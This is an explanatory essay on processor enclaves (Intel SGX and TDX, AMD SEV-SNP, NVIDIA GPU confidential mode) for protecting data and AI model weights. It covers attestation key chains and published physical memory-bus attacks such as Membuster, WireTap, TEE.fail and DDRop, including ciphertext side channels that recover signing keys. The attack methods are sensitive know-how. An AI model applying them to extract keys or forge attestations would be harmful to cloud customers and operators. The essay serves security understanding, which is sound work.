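# Physical attacks on processor enclaves, and why confidential AI needs more than enclaves

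## What an enclave protects and how it proves itself

Organisations often process their data on machines that belong to someone else. A hospital sends patient records to a cloud provider for analysis. An AI developer copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, onto servers in another company's data centre. Encryption protects the records and the weights on the network and on disk, but an ordinary processor must have them unencrypted to compute with them. During that time, the operator (whoever runs the server and controls its system software) can read them out of memory.

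Processor makers address this problem with enclaves. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a processor's work that the hardware isolates from the operating system and the operator. Computing this way is called confidential computing. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition used by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, in which an enclave provides "a level of assurance" about the confidentiality of data and the integrity of data and code. The definition leaves open how much assurance an enclave provides and against whom.

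### What the hardware shuts out

A cloud server usually runs many customers' virtual machines under a hypervisor, the software that divides the physical server among them. Without enclaves, the hypervisor has total control over these machines. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, it can read and write any region of memory, choose which physical memory each virtual machine uses, and pause, copy or move a virtual machine at will. A cloud company can vet its staff and audit their access, but customers have to trust that it does.

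An enclave removes most of these powers. The hypervisor still decides when the enclave runs, and it can switch the enclave off altogether (none of these designs promises availability). It should not be able to read what the enclave computes, or change it without detection. Four products matter here:

| Product | Maker | What it encloses | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX (Software Guard Extensions) | Intel | Selected code and data of a single program | Xeon server processors; Intel began in 2015 with personal computers, then dropped it from them |
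| TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) | Intel | A whole virtual machine | Xeon server processors, 4th generation onward |
| SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) | AMD | A whole virtual machine | EPYC server processors |
| Confidential computing mode | NVIDIA | Work on a graphics processor (GPU), tied to an enclave on the host processor | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs |

The main tradeoff between enclosing a program and enclosing a virtual machine is between developer effort and the amount of code that must be trustworthy. With SGX, as Michaud and colleagues describe it, developers must adapt their software and choose which parts to protect, and a wrong choice can leak the secret. In return, very little code has to be trustworthy. TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Existing software can run there with few changes, but a flaw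 in any of it is a flaw inside the enclave.

NVIDIA's mode cannot operate without a confidential virtual machine on the host processor, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100 GPU. A weakness in TDX or SEV-SNP therefore also weakens the protection of the AI model on the GPU.

### One value on its way to memory

When a program inside a TDX virtual machine updates a patient's record, the new value sits unencrypted in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. The processor keeps other software away from it through access control, checking each request and refusing unauthorized ones. Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) stress in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that access control and encryption are separate mechanisms. SGX encrypts data only as it leaves the processor package, and it uses one key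 for all the enclaves on a machine, so encryption does not isolate those enclaves from one another.

Eventually the cache needs room and pushes the value out as part of a 64-byte unit called a cache line. The line passes through the memory controller, the part of the chip that drives the memory modules. The upper bits of the line's address carry a number that selects a key, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), a guide by IBM researchers. The controller finds that key in an internal table that no software can read, and encrypts the line with it. The processor generates a separate random key for each TDX virtual machine when the machine is created.

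From here on, the data is ciphertext. It crosses the memory bus, the wires between the processor and the memory modules, and is stored in the modules' DRAM chips. When the program next needs the record, the controller fetches the line and decrypts it as it enters the chip. AMD's design is similar. Asad and colleagues explain that data is encrypted at the edge of the chip because the design treats the chip as trustworthy and encrypting at every cache access would be unacceptably slow.

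The cipher is AES in a mode (XTS, or the related XEX on older AMD parts) that mixes in the address, so in outline

ciphertext = E(key, address, data).

The address is an input to the encryption, so the same record stored at two addresses gives two different ciphertexts. But the encryption is deterministic. It uses no counter or random number, so if the program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext goes out over the bus both times.

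TDX also stores one extra bit with each line to mark it as enclave memory, typically in the spare storage that server memory modules have for error correction. If the hypervisor tries to read a marked line, the memory controller returns a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext (Intel, 2026).

To send data to a GPU, the confidential virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a staging area outside its own protected memory. The GPU then reads it from there over PCIe, the standard link between processors and add-in devices. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 GPU leaves this data unencrypted in the memory inside its own package and on direct links between GPUs, and that the later B100 encrypts it in both places.

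### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Memory protection can mean three things, and a design can offer one without the others. For example, suppose an enclave keeps a bank balance of 500 at some address in memory.

Confidentiality means that someone who reads the memory module learns nothing about the 500. Encryption is the tool for this.

Integrity is the guarantee that the processor detects altered memory contents. An attacker who flips bits of the ciphertext cannot choose what it will decrypt to, but without a check the enclave may use the corrupted result, such as a wrong account balance. The usual check is a short tag, which the processor computes from the ciphertext with a secret key and stores beside the data. On every read, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one.

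Freshness means that memory returns the latest value written. An attacker could copy the ciphertext while the balance is 500, wait until the customer has spent 450, and put the old copy back. It would still decrypt to 500. The tag wouldn't expose the swap, because the attacker can copy and restore the old tag too. To detect it, the processor needs a record of which version is current, kept where nobody outside can roll it back. The original SGX used a tree of counters with its root on the chip, but Intel dropped the tree when it brought SGX to large servers.

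Tracking who owns each page of memory protects integrity and freshness against a hostile hypervisor with less overhead. SEV-SNP keeps a table with one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. The entry records which virtual machine owns the page, at what address that machine expects to see it, and whether the machine has accepted it. Asad and colleagues explain that a hypervisor trying to swap in another page at an address must first register the new page in the table, and the hardware always clears the "accepted" mark when it does so. At the next access, the processor finds the mark missing and raises a fault. The virtual machine should then shut down, because it has a record of already accepting a page at that address. They state that under SEV-SNP, a virtual machine reading its private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an exception. The table works because all the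 hypervisor's commands have to go through the processor.

### Attestation

An enclave's protections don't help a customer who cannot tell whether the enclave exists. The operator could run the customer's program on an ordinary virtual machine, or run a different program, and claim otherwise. Attestation lets the customer check. It is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the code running in an enclave and the kind of processor it runs on.

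It begins with measurement. As an AMD server builds a confidential virtual machine, a separate small processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, folds each page of initial memory into a running hash (a short fingerprint of data):

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions).

Each step includes the previous step's result, so changing a single byte, or loading the same pages in another order, gives a different final digest. TDX measures the virtual machine's firmware in a similar way at the start, and provides four more registers for what loads afterwards, such as the operating system's kernel. Software can only extend these registers, replacing the old value with a hash of the old value and the new entry, so it cannot erase the record of what ran earlier.

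Next the enclave requests a report. The hardware puts in the measurement, the versions of the processor's firmware, and 64 bytes that the enclave chooses. The relying party, meaning the person or program that checks the attestation before handing anything over, can send a random number and check that it appears in those 64 bytes, which rules out a replay of an old report. The enclave can also include the hash of a public key it has just made. The relying party then has grounds to believe that an encrypted connection set up with that key ends inside the enclave rather than at a machine in between.

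The report must carry a signature that the relying party can verify. On AMD processors, the Secure Processor signs the report with a key that it derives from secrets in the chip's fuses and from the firmware versions. AMD issues a certificate for that key. An intermediate AMD key signs the certificate, and AMD's root key signs the intermediate one. The relying party keeps its own copy of the public root key and checks each signature in turn, from the root down to the report.

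A valid signature shows only that genuine hardware made the report. According to Asad and colleagues, the relying party must still check that nobody has revoked the certificates, the firmware is recent enough, debugging is off, the 64 bytes are the expected ones, and the measurement matches. To check the measurement, it must have worked out the correct value in advance from software that compiles to exactly the same bytes each time. Even a different timestamp in the compiled code would prevent a match. A match identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is trustworthy.

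The next step, and the purpose of attestation, is to release a secret to the enclave. Cheng and colleagues describe a TDX virtual machine that starts with its disk still encrypted. A small program in the unencrypted part obtains the attestation and sends it to a server the customer controls. The customer's files become readable, inside protected memory, only after that server checks the attestation and returns the disk key. AI models can be delivered the same way. NVIDIA describes a check that covers measurements from TDX or SEV-SNP and a report from the GPU, signed with a private key fused into the GPU at manufacture. After this check, the virtual machine can receive the keys that decrypt the model. The exchange typically happens once, at startup. From then on, the secret is on the machine running the enclave, and the relying party has only the protection the enclave actually provides.

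### Intel's chain of keys

Intel takes more steps than AMD to produce a signed report, and the details greatly affect how useful a stolen key is. A new TDX report carries a code that the processor computes with an internal key, so only the same machine can verify it. The Quoting Enclave, Intel software on that machine, verifies the code and then signs the report with its attestation key. Anyone can check the signed report, which is called a quote.

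But the Quoting Enclave generated the attestation key itself, so outsiders need a reason to trust the key. A second piece of Intel software, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, confirms that the Quoting Enclave is genuine and on the same machine. It then signs the public half of the attestation key with another key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), for which Intel issues a certificate.

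Intel can do this because it can compute the PCK too. Johnson and colleagues explain that in the original single-processor scheme, the PCK comes from a root key in the processor's fuses, and Intel keeps a copy of that root key. Processors in the same server need a shared identity, so they generate new platform keys during setup. Intel's current guide for operators, *Infrastructure Setup*, requires every TDX server to register, even one with a single processor. The server sends Intel a manifest of its processors along with the platform keys, encrypted so that only Intel's registration service can read them. If the processors are genuine, Intel derives the PCK and certifies it.

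A relying party that checks a quote thus follows this chain:

Intel's root certificate → PCK → attestation key → quote.

Each arrow is a signature, which can be trusted only while the key behind it stays secret. Anyone who obtained an attestation key could sign a quote with any measurement, for code running on any machine, and the signature would still verify. Someone with the PCK could also certify attestation keys of their own. Cheng and colleagues count attacks on attestation among the threats TDX must address because a counterfeit enclave could collect secrets even from customers who had done all their checks.

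The Quoting Enclave and the Provisioning Certification Enclave are both SGX enclaves. Intel built TDX's attestation on its existing system for SGX, and operators must enable SGX on any server that will produce TDX quotes, according to Intel's guide. A customer who never runs an SGX program may therefore still depend on SGX, because an SGX enclave holds the attestation key. If SGX fails to protect its secrets on a server, TDX quotes from that server provide little assurance, even if TDX itself remains secure.

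Intel is working on a replacement for the SGX route to producing quotes. *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension* (Xu, 2026), a set of Linux kernel changes proposed in June 2026, describes an add-on that lets TDX's own trusted software produce quotes without an SGX enclave. Intel still lists the add-on's specification among its documents for community review, and its guide for current Xeon servers describes the SGX route.

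### Software control and physical access

The operator of a server may control its software, have physical access to its hardware, or both. Software control covers the hypervisor, the host operating system and often the firmware, and an attacker can gain it remotely by breaking in. Someone with physical access can open the case, pull out a memory module, attach probes to the bus, or fit a circuit board between a module and its slot. A repair technician may have this access without having any passwords.

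In a commercial cloud, the same company usually runs the hypervisor and controls the building, so an enclave's protection depends partly on the company it is meant to guard against. As Asad and colleagues acknowledge, SEV-SNP's threat model treats the company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor, but assumes it won't physically tamper with the running machine.

Access checks, ownership bits and the page table of SEV-SNP all act on requests that pass through the processor. Someone with physical access to the memory bus can bypass them and work directly with the signals on the wires, so only the encryption, and any tag stored with the data, still protects the memory. An ordinary quote does not help the customer judge that risk, because it identifies a processor and its software but not who has physical access to the machine. Intel has published a separate scheme, Platform Ownership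 Endorsements, to supply that information.

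## What the manufacturers' documents promise against physical attack

Intel built the first version of SGX to withstand an attacker who can reach the memory modules. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, set out its threat model, the attackers and attacks that the design should withstand. The attacker controls all the software on the machine and can read, change, copy and restore anything in memory. Only the inside of the processor package is out of reach. Keysight, a maker of test equipment, is therefore wrong about early SGX when its *Security Highlight* (2025) states that the threat models of confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

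### The counter tree in early SGX

Early SGX had a hardware unit next to the memory controller, the memory encryption engine, which looked after a fixed region of memory (128 MB by default). For every 64-byte line of data in the region, the engine kept a 56-bit counter called the version, which changed at each write. The version was an input to the encryption:

ciphertext = data XOR AES(key, address, version).

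XOR compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. A version never repeated under the same key, so writing the same data to the same address twice produced two unrelated ciphertexts. The engine also computed a 56-bit tag for each line from the ciphertext, the address and the version.

The chip had no room for the versions, so they were kept in ordinary memory. Without further protection, an attacker could have restored an old line with its old tag and version, and the three would have matched. To prevent this, the engine protected the versions with a tree of further counters. Eight 56-bit versions shared a 64-byte line with a 56-bit tag. That tag depended on a counter one level up, which changed whenever any of the eight versions did. These counters were also stored eight to a line, with a tag that depended on a counter in the next level. There were three such levels in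 memory, and the top of the tree was in 4 KB of storage on the chip.

In the bank balance example, the attacker puts back the ciphertext for 500 with its old tag and version. The line of versions then fails its own check. If the attacker also restores the counter above it, the next level fails, and so on up to the top, where the attacker would have to change a counter inside the processor. So at some level an old value is checked against a current counter, and the tags don't match. The engine then discards the data and locks the memory controller. The machine hangs, and after a restart it uses new keys.

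The attacker could also guess a tag. A guess has one chance in 2⁵⁶ of being right, and each wrong guess forces a restart. Gueron calculated that even if a restart took one millisecond, far less than on any real machine, a correct guess would take about two million years on average.

Gueron considered replay protection critical to attestation as well as to data. Without it, an attacker could load a forged enclave, record its memory, load the genuine enclave and then replace its memory with the recorded copy. The processor would still report the genuine enclave's identity.

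Gueron acknowledged that the engine did not hide when a program wrote to memory or which addresses it wrote to. The engine also slowed programs down. In a test of a Go-playing program with ten input files, the slowdown ranged from 2.2% to 14% and averaged 5.5%. The program fitted entirely inside the protected region, where only 96 MB of the 128 MB was usable. The versions, tags, counters and alignment gaps took up the rest.

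### Why Intel dropped the tree for servers

Reading and checking one line could take six memory accesses, one each for the data, its tag, its version and the three tree levels in memory. The engine kept recently used counters in its own small cache, and if the version was there, it needed only two accesses.

Servers needed much more protected memory, partly because customers had begun to put whole applications inside enclaves. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, give the increase as 512 MB to 1 TB. Johnson and colleagues considered two ways of stretching the tree to cover more memory. One was to enlarge the part on the chip. But that only increases the protected memory in proportion, so if 4 KB of storage covers 128 MB, covering 1 TB takes 32 MB of storage on the chip. The other was to add levels to the tree, each of which multiplies the protected memory by 8:

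1 TB ÷ 512 MB = 2,048

8³ = 512 and 8⁴ = 4,096.

Going from 512 MB to 1 TB adds four levels to the tree, and each may add a memory access whenever the processor reads a line. If the 512 MB design needed up to six accesses, the 1 TB design would need up to ten. Space is also a problem, because a 1 TB region would lose 256 GB if overhead still took up a quarter of it, as it did early on.

Johnson and colleagues called the choice a trade-off between performance and security. They removed the tree, which left only a small delay for encryption on each memory access. They gave no measurement of how slow a server with a tree would have been, so their paper explains Intel's decision without showing that it was the only practical one. Gueron's 5.5% doesn't show whether a tree would have been practical on a server either, because the slowdown depends heavily on how often a program has to access main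 memory, and server programs can use far more than 96 MB.

Intel kept the stronger protection only on the link between the processors in a two-processor server. Enclave data travels over this link, and attackers can reach it from outside the packages. Johnson and colleagues encrypted the link with a scheme that uses counters and detects both tampering and replay. Counters need little storage on a link because the two ends only have to track the messages passing between them, whereas memory needs a counter for every stored line. The server still does not detect replay on the wires to its memory.

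### What repeated ciphertext reveals

Without versions, the encryption has only the key, the address and the data to work with. In AES-XTS, the mode that current servers use, the memory controller divides each 64-byte line into four blocks of 16 bytes. For each block it computes a mask from the address and the block's position (cryptographers call the address the "tweak"), and then

ciphertext = AES(key, data XOR mask) XOR mask.

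The mask is different at every address, so encrypted data that an attacker moves to another address won't decrypt correctly there. The scheme has low overhead because the ciphertext is exactly as long as the data and there is nothing else to store or fetch. But the mask at any one address stays the same until the key changes.

Suppose a program writes zeros, then ones, then zeros again to the same 16 bytes of memory. The letters stand for the ciphertexts that someone watching the memory bus would see:

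| Write | Data | Early SGX | Current server |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All zeros | P | A |
| Second | All ones | Q | B |
| Third | All zeros | R | A |

In early SGX, the observer sees three unrelated values, but on a current server they see that the third equals the first, even without the key. If they know that the program clears its memory before using it, they can work out that A means zeros at this address. If the only other possible value is all ones, they also know what B means and can then read everything the program writes there.

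The same method works for any data with few possible values. An attacker who can get the enclave to write known values to an address records the ciphertext of each to build a dictionary for that address. A random 16-byte key has far too many possible values for this, but software often processes a secret key a few bits at a time, and each step may fetch one of a few table entries. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys by recognising those entries.

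Someone who steals a memory module sees the encrypted contents of each address only once, so they have nothing to compare them with. The encryption can therefore protect well against theft of a module and still fail against someone who watches the module in use.

Deterministic encryption was also a weakness against hypervisors, because older AMD processors let the hypervisor read a virtual machine's ciphertext and watch it change. Newer ones offer "ciphertext hiding", in which, according to Asad and colleagues, the memory controller gives the ciphertext only to the virtual machine that owns it. This does not protect the ciphertext as it travels over the bus.

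### The limits that Intel and AMD stated

Johnson and colleagues compared the old and new designs in a table. Against software attacks, the new design keeps confidentiality, integrity and replay protection. Against hardware attacks, their answers were:

| Protection | Early SGX | SGX on large servers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes, with a footnote |
| Integrity | Yes | No |
| Replay protection (freshness) | Yes | No |

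The footnote makes the remaining "yes" much narrower. It limits confidentiality to attacks where the adversary sees the ciphertext only once, and not while the system is changing the data. An attacker with an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot, sees the ciphertext at every write. Intel first published this paper in March 2021, more than four years before researchers announced the interposer attacks of autumn 2025.

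After dropping the tree, Intel also had to replace the protection it had given against some software attacks. The tree had caught changes made through aliasing, where two addresses lead to the same physical storage. Johnson and colleagues used the marker bit stored with each line to catch ordinary software that reaches enclave memory through an alias. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has written, the system disables SGX. They found no hardware check that could work while the machine is running for two aliased addresses that are both inside enclave memory, so trusted firmware looks for such aliases when the machine starts. That is reasonable against software, but it assumes that nobody changes how the memory responds after startup.

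AMD claimed broader protection against physical attacks in 2016 than in 2020. In slides from August 2016, AMD (2016) listed probing the physical memory interface and installing a device that accesses a virtual machine's memory among the attacks that its first memory encryption products defended against. *SEV-SNP: Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More* (2020), an AMD white paper, covers "cold boot" attacks, in which someone analyses the memory chips offline. It puts integrity attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope, and describes them as "very complex" and requiring a lot of local access and resources.

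The white paper's table of threats has two entries for physical attacks, one for offline analysis of memory and one for active corruption of it, and neither covers listening to the bus of a running machine. Yet when Chuang and colleagues did that, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) cited the same table as grounds for treating all physical attacks as out of scope. A customer reading the white paper in 2020 could reasonably have thought that encryption protected against this kind of listening. Asad and colleagues are clearer, and place both interposers and memory probing outside the threat model. But elsewhere they too say that AMD's basic memory encryption protects against "memory bus probing".

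Both companies have kept to their position as the attacks have improved:

- On 30 September 2025, AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) responded to Battering RAM, an attack with an interposer that creates aliases. AMD planned no mitigation because the attack was outside its published threat model.
- Intel responded to Battering RAM and to WireTap, which listens to the bus, by referring back to its 2021 paper. It described its memory encryption as giving "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers, with no integrity or replay protection. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier that the industry gives to a vulnerability. For attacks that use aliases, it pointed to an optional integrity mode on newer processors.
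- On 28 October 2025, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledged that researchers had extended the listening attack to newer Xeon processors with DDR5 memory, and left the scope statement unchanged.
- In September 2026, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, both companies placed DDRop, which discards writes to memory, outside their threat models as well.

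Calling an attack out of scope means that the manufacturer doesn't regard it as a product defect, but it doesn't make the customer's data any safer. Intel advised relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and said that platform owners can help by identifying which platform certificates they hold. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update (new low-level instructions for the processor) cannot alter the encryption engine, so customers of existing servers can't expect the encryption itself to change.

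### Should customers have to trust the host?

Hardly anyone disputes what the technical documents exclude, but people disagree about whether the exclusion makes sense in a product that customers buy so they don't have to trust the company running the server.

Asad and colleagues defend the decision to leave physical attacks out by separating the company's role as physical host, which SEV-SNP trusts, from its role as operator of the hypervisor. They argue that the interposer attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision, because the attacks show that a different defence is needed, which the host has to provide. There is some sense in this, since an intruder who takes over a cloud company's management software could reach many servers from another country, but has to get someone to each server to fit an interposer. AMD's white paper also gives bugs in the provider's infrastructure as a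 reason for isolating virtual machines, and an enclave can limit the damage from those bugs even if it offers little protection against the provider's own technicians.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects the exclusion of physical attacks. He grants that the attacks need physical access, but replies that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, similarly argue that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. If the provider is the adversary, it makes little sense to assume that it will attack only through software.

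Chuang and colleagues make a more specific criticism of how people use enclaves. Manufacturers design server enclaves for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security. But some blockchain services use enclaves specifically to avoid trusting operators. Anyone can join such a network with a server anywhere, as long as it presents a valid attestation. The operator may be an anonymous stranger who keeps the machine at home and could make money by reading its memory. Asad and colleagues' distinction doesn't help here, because nobody has reason to trust this person as a physical host.

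Rob Stubbs, a reader who replied to Schneier, defended the manufacturers on engineering grounds. He argued that a processor can hardly protect a whole computer from every physical threat, because that requires the anti-tamper mechanisms found in hardware security modules, specialised devices for guarding keys. He still valued enclaves for keeping out malicious software on the same machine and for attesting to what is running. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a separate AMD product with tamper protection, a line of Versal chips with a layer of sensors bonded to the back. These are not server processors, and samples are due in the second half of 2027.

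Stubbs is probably right about the engineering, but that excuses the manufacturers only if customers know what they are getting. In their technical documents, the manufacturers promise protection from a hacked hypervisor or a prying administrator, but they don't promise to keep data secret from a provider determined to read it.

### Broad claims and narrow documents

Manufacturers have often described enclaves in ways that suggest the stronger promise. Johnson and colleagues open their paper by saying that server owners would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data", whether on purpose or through a breach. In the table several pages later, integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks become "no". AMD's white paper also begins with customers who want to protect their work from the cloud administrator.

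AMD's presentations went further. In *SEV-SNP Overview*, Singh told developers that the technology was useful in "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted", though Singh wrote on the same slide that SEV-SNP protects against a malicious hypervisor "in specific ways". AMD's slides on attestation headed the threat model "Untrusted Cloud Provider" and listed the provider as trusted for availability. Readers had to consult the white paper to learn that AMD also trusted the provider not to tamper with the memory bus.

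The broad version of the promise has reached the public. In *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), an article about an attack that gets around memory encryption, The Hacker News told readers that with such encryption even someone with physical access sees "only scrambled data". Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, found that chipmakers do not display their exclusions prominently and sometimes make confusing statements about them. Goodin also counted more than a dozen organisations that had made wrong or misleading claims about enclaves. These organisations pass the claims on to customers who may never see a manufacturer's threat model.

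### Who can reach the memory modules

De Meulemeester and colleagues name three ways an attacker could get physical access to a server in a data centre. These are possibilities rather than reported incidents, and some give more reason than others to doubt that the host can be trusted.

The most obvious attackers are insiders, such as the technicians, system administrators and contractors who work around server racks. DDRop needs one short visit to fit the interposer, and the rest of the attack runs in software. The attacker also needs control of the server's system software, so a technician may not get far alone but could by working with an administrator. A company can make this harder with guards, cameras and rules about who may open a machine.

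Those measures don't stop an attacker in the supply chain from planting an interposer, or swapping in a modified memory module, while a server is in transit or being set up. The host therefore has to inspect its hardware as well as guard its building.

Legal compulsion is the hardest case to reconcile with trust in the host. A court or government could order a cloud company to give it physical access to a machine, and even an honest company with excellent security may have to comply. The company also controls the hypervisor, so it can supply both the physical access and the software control that the attack needs. Intel's and AMD's documents offer no assurance on this point to a customer who chose an enclave so that the provider would have no readable data to hand over.

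Physical access can be even easier outside large data centres. Goodin notes that chipmakers promote enclaves for edge servers, which companies install in remote places close to their users, where physical access is among the main threats.

How much all this matters depends on the cost and skill an attack requires. A threat model can't establish either, since it records what the designers meant to protect. In 2020 AMD judged attacks on a running memory bus to be very complex, which was not an unusual view at the time. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier work that priced the equipment at about $170,000. They built their own equipment for under $1,000, with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The parts for De Meulemeester and colleagues' DDRop interposer cost $159.

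## Experiments that listen to the memory bus

An attacker can learn a great deal from a server's memory bus without changing anything on it. An interposer copies the digital signals between the processor and one memory module, and an analyser records them for later study. Checks for altered or outdated data, even the counter tree of early SGX, would not stop this attack because they would have nothing to detect.

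Three experiments show how this kind of attack developed. DDR5 memory modules are the generation after DDR4, and their higher speed makes their signals harder to record.

| Experiment | Machines | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2019) | A desktop computer with early SGX and DDR4 memory | An analyser of a kind that cost up to $170,000 | Words from a document and from searches of an email index |
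| WireTap (September 2025) | An Intel server with SGX and DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel servers with SGX and TDX, and AMD servers with SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), and signing keys from software in an AMD confidential virtual machine |

### What addresses reveal

A memory module needs an address for every read or write, so addresses cross the bus unencrypted even when the data is encrypted. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) used these addresses to work out what an enclave was doing. Their attack, Membuster, worked against the original SGX despite its counters and integrity tree, and did not require breaking its encryption.

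They first targeted Hunspell, the spell checker in LibreOffice, Chrome and Firefox, and ran it inside an enclave on a confidential document. Hunspell sorts its dictionary into many short lists. To check a word, it calculates which list the word belongs to and reads down that list until it finds a match, so it reads different memory addresses for different words. Because the dictionary is public, an attacker can run the same software beforehand, note the addresses for every word, and later match them to the recorded traffic.

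The second target was Memcached, a database that keeps its contents in memory. Lee and colleagues assumed that a mail server used it to store a keyword index. Each keyword has a fixed place in one large table, so the address of a lookup indicates the keyword. An attacker can find the table by emailing the victim a known word and seeing which address the server reads.

A hostile operating system can already see which 4-kilobyte page of memory an enclave touches, but an attacker watching the bus can see which 64-byte line, which is much more revealing. When Lee and colleagues simulated an attack on Memcached using only page-level information, they recovered 29% of the words, and those were common ones such as "the" and "of".

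Their main obstacle was the processor's cache. The processor reads from memory only when the data is not already in the cache, so a word that comes up often may leave no trace on the bus. Switching the cache off would have slowed the enclave so much that the victim could easily have noticed. Instead, Lee and colleagues used the operating system's control over where an enclave's pages go in physical memory. The physical address of data determines which part of the cache can hold it. They put the pages they wanted to observe at addresses that shared the same small part of the cache, so the victim program kept pushing its own data out. They called this technique cache squeezing. In some runs, other programs on the machine also competed for that part of the cache.

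Squeezing raised the share of words recovered from 34% to 82% for Memcached, and from 44% to 96% for a document of 10,000 random words in Hunspell. The text of *The Wizard of Oz* was harder to recover because each distinct word appears about 15 times and tends to stay in the cache. Squeezing alone recovered no more than 21% of it, and the extra competition raised this to 85%. Hunspell ran up to 36% slower during the attack, while Memcached ran slightly faster.

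These rates are probably somewhat optimistic. Lee and colleagues ran each setting only once because they had little time with the analyser, a proprietary one borrowed from the memory maker SK Hynix. When the traffic from Hunspell fitted several readings of the document, they scored the high-ranking reading closest to the true text, but a real attacker would not have the true text to compare against. They had also replaced any words missing from the dictionary. But even a much lower rate would reveal the subject of a document, and often most of its content.

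Addresses are less useful for stealing keys. Some older encryption software runs different code depending on the key, but that code runs so often that it stays in the cache, and Lee and colleagues considered such keys difficult to get from the bus. The later experiments got keys by also looking at the encrypted data.

### What changes in ciphertext reveal

Current servers encrypt memory deterministically, so an attacker can learn secrets by observing when ciphertext repeats or changes, without decrypting it. Researchers call this a ciphertext side channel.

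Researchers first exploited this weakness in software. In *CIPHERLEAKS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) acted as a malicious hypervisor on an AMD server. Whenever an AMD processor pauses a confidential virtual machine, it saves the machine's registers (small stores for the values in use) in an encrypted page of memory. The hypervisor could not decrypt this page, but by watching its ciphertext change, the researchers extracted keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

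AMD responded with a feature, offered from the third generation of its EPYC server processors onward, that scrambles the registers with a new value before each save. But Li, Wilke and colleagues found in *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP* that any page of a virtual machine's memory could leak in the same way as the saved registers, including the pages where programs keep their ordinary working data.

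*CipherGuard* (2025), a paper on defending against these attacks, names two ways to use the leak. In a collision attack, the attacker only needs to see whether the ciphertext at an address has changed. In a dictionary attack, the attacker matches ciphertexts to known values, as in the earlier example of zeros and ones.

AMD (2022) showed developers how an attacker with a dictionary of ciphertexts can work out a secret in parts, even when the whole secret looks too large to guess. Suppose a program stores an 8-byte secret across two 16-byte encryption blocks, with the first byte at the end of one block and the other seven at the start of the next. The whole secret has 2⁶⁴ possible values, but if the rest of the first block never changes, that block has only 256 possible ciphertexts, one for each value of the secret's first byte.

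In its guidance, AMD named two attackers who might do this: a malicious hypervisor and someone with physical access who monitors the memory bus. So AMD had described the principle of TEE.fail to software developers more than three years before the attack appeared.

### Why constant-time code still leaks

Developers of encryption software have known for decades that a program can leak a key through its timing or its use of memory. The standard remedy is constant-time code, which takes the same time, follows the same steps and accesses the same addresses whatever the key is. This would stop an attacker who sees only addresses, but not one who sees ciphertext, because the data the program writes still depends on the key.

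Consider a routine that must exchange two values, A and B, if a secret bit is 1, and leave them alone if it is 0. A careless programmer would skip the exchange when the bit is 0, and an attacker could notice the missing step. The constant-time version does the same arithmetic either way and always writes both values back to memory. As *Zebrafix* (2025) explains, the ciphertext still gives the bit away:

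| Secret bit | What the routine writes | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same A and B as before | Both ciphertexts stay the same |
| 1 | B in place of A, and A in place of B | Both ciphertexts change |

The Montgomery ladder, a common method of producing digital signatures, performs such an exchange for every bit of a secret number. AMD used it as its example of vulnerable code. An attacker who watches the two memory locations throughout the calculation can recover the secret number one bit at a time.

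This weakness is widespread. In *CipherH*, Deng, Li and colleagues built a tool to search for it and found more than 200 vulnerable points in three major encryption libraries, OpenSSL, MbedTLS and WolfSSL. The libraries' developers had taken care to hide timing and addresses, but they assumed that nobody could watch the contents of memory change.

### From ciphertext to a signing key

The most valuable secrets on an enclave server are the keys that sign attestations. The attacks on them exploit a property of ECDSA, a widely used digital signature algorithm. The signer has a permanent private key, d. For each signature, it also picks a new random number, k, which it must keep secret.

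The signer first multiplies a fixed public point on a curve by k, using a special kind of arithmetic, and derives a number r from the result. It then computes

s = (h + r·d) / k mod n.

Here h is a hash of the message and n is a large public number. "Mod n" means that only the remainder after dividing by n is kept. Dividing by k means finding the number that gives the right remainder when multiplied by k. The signature consists of r and s.

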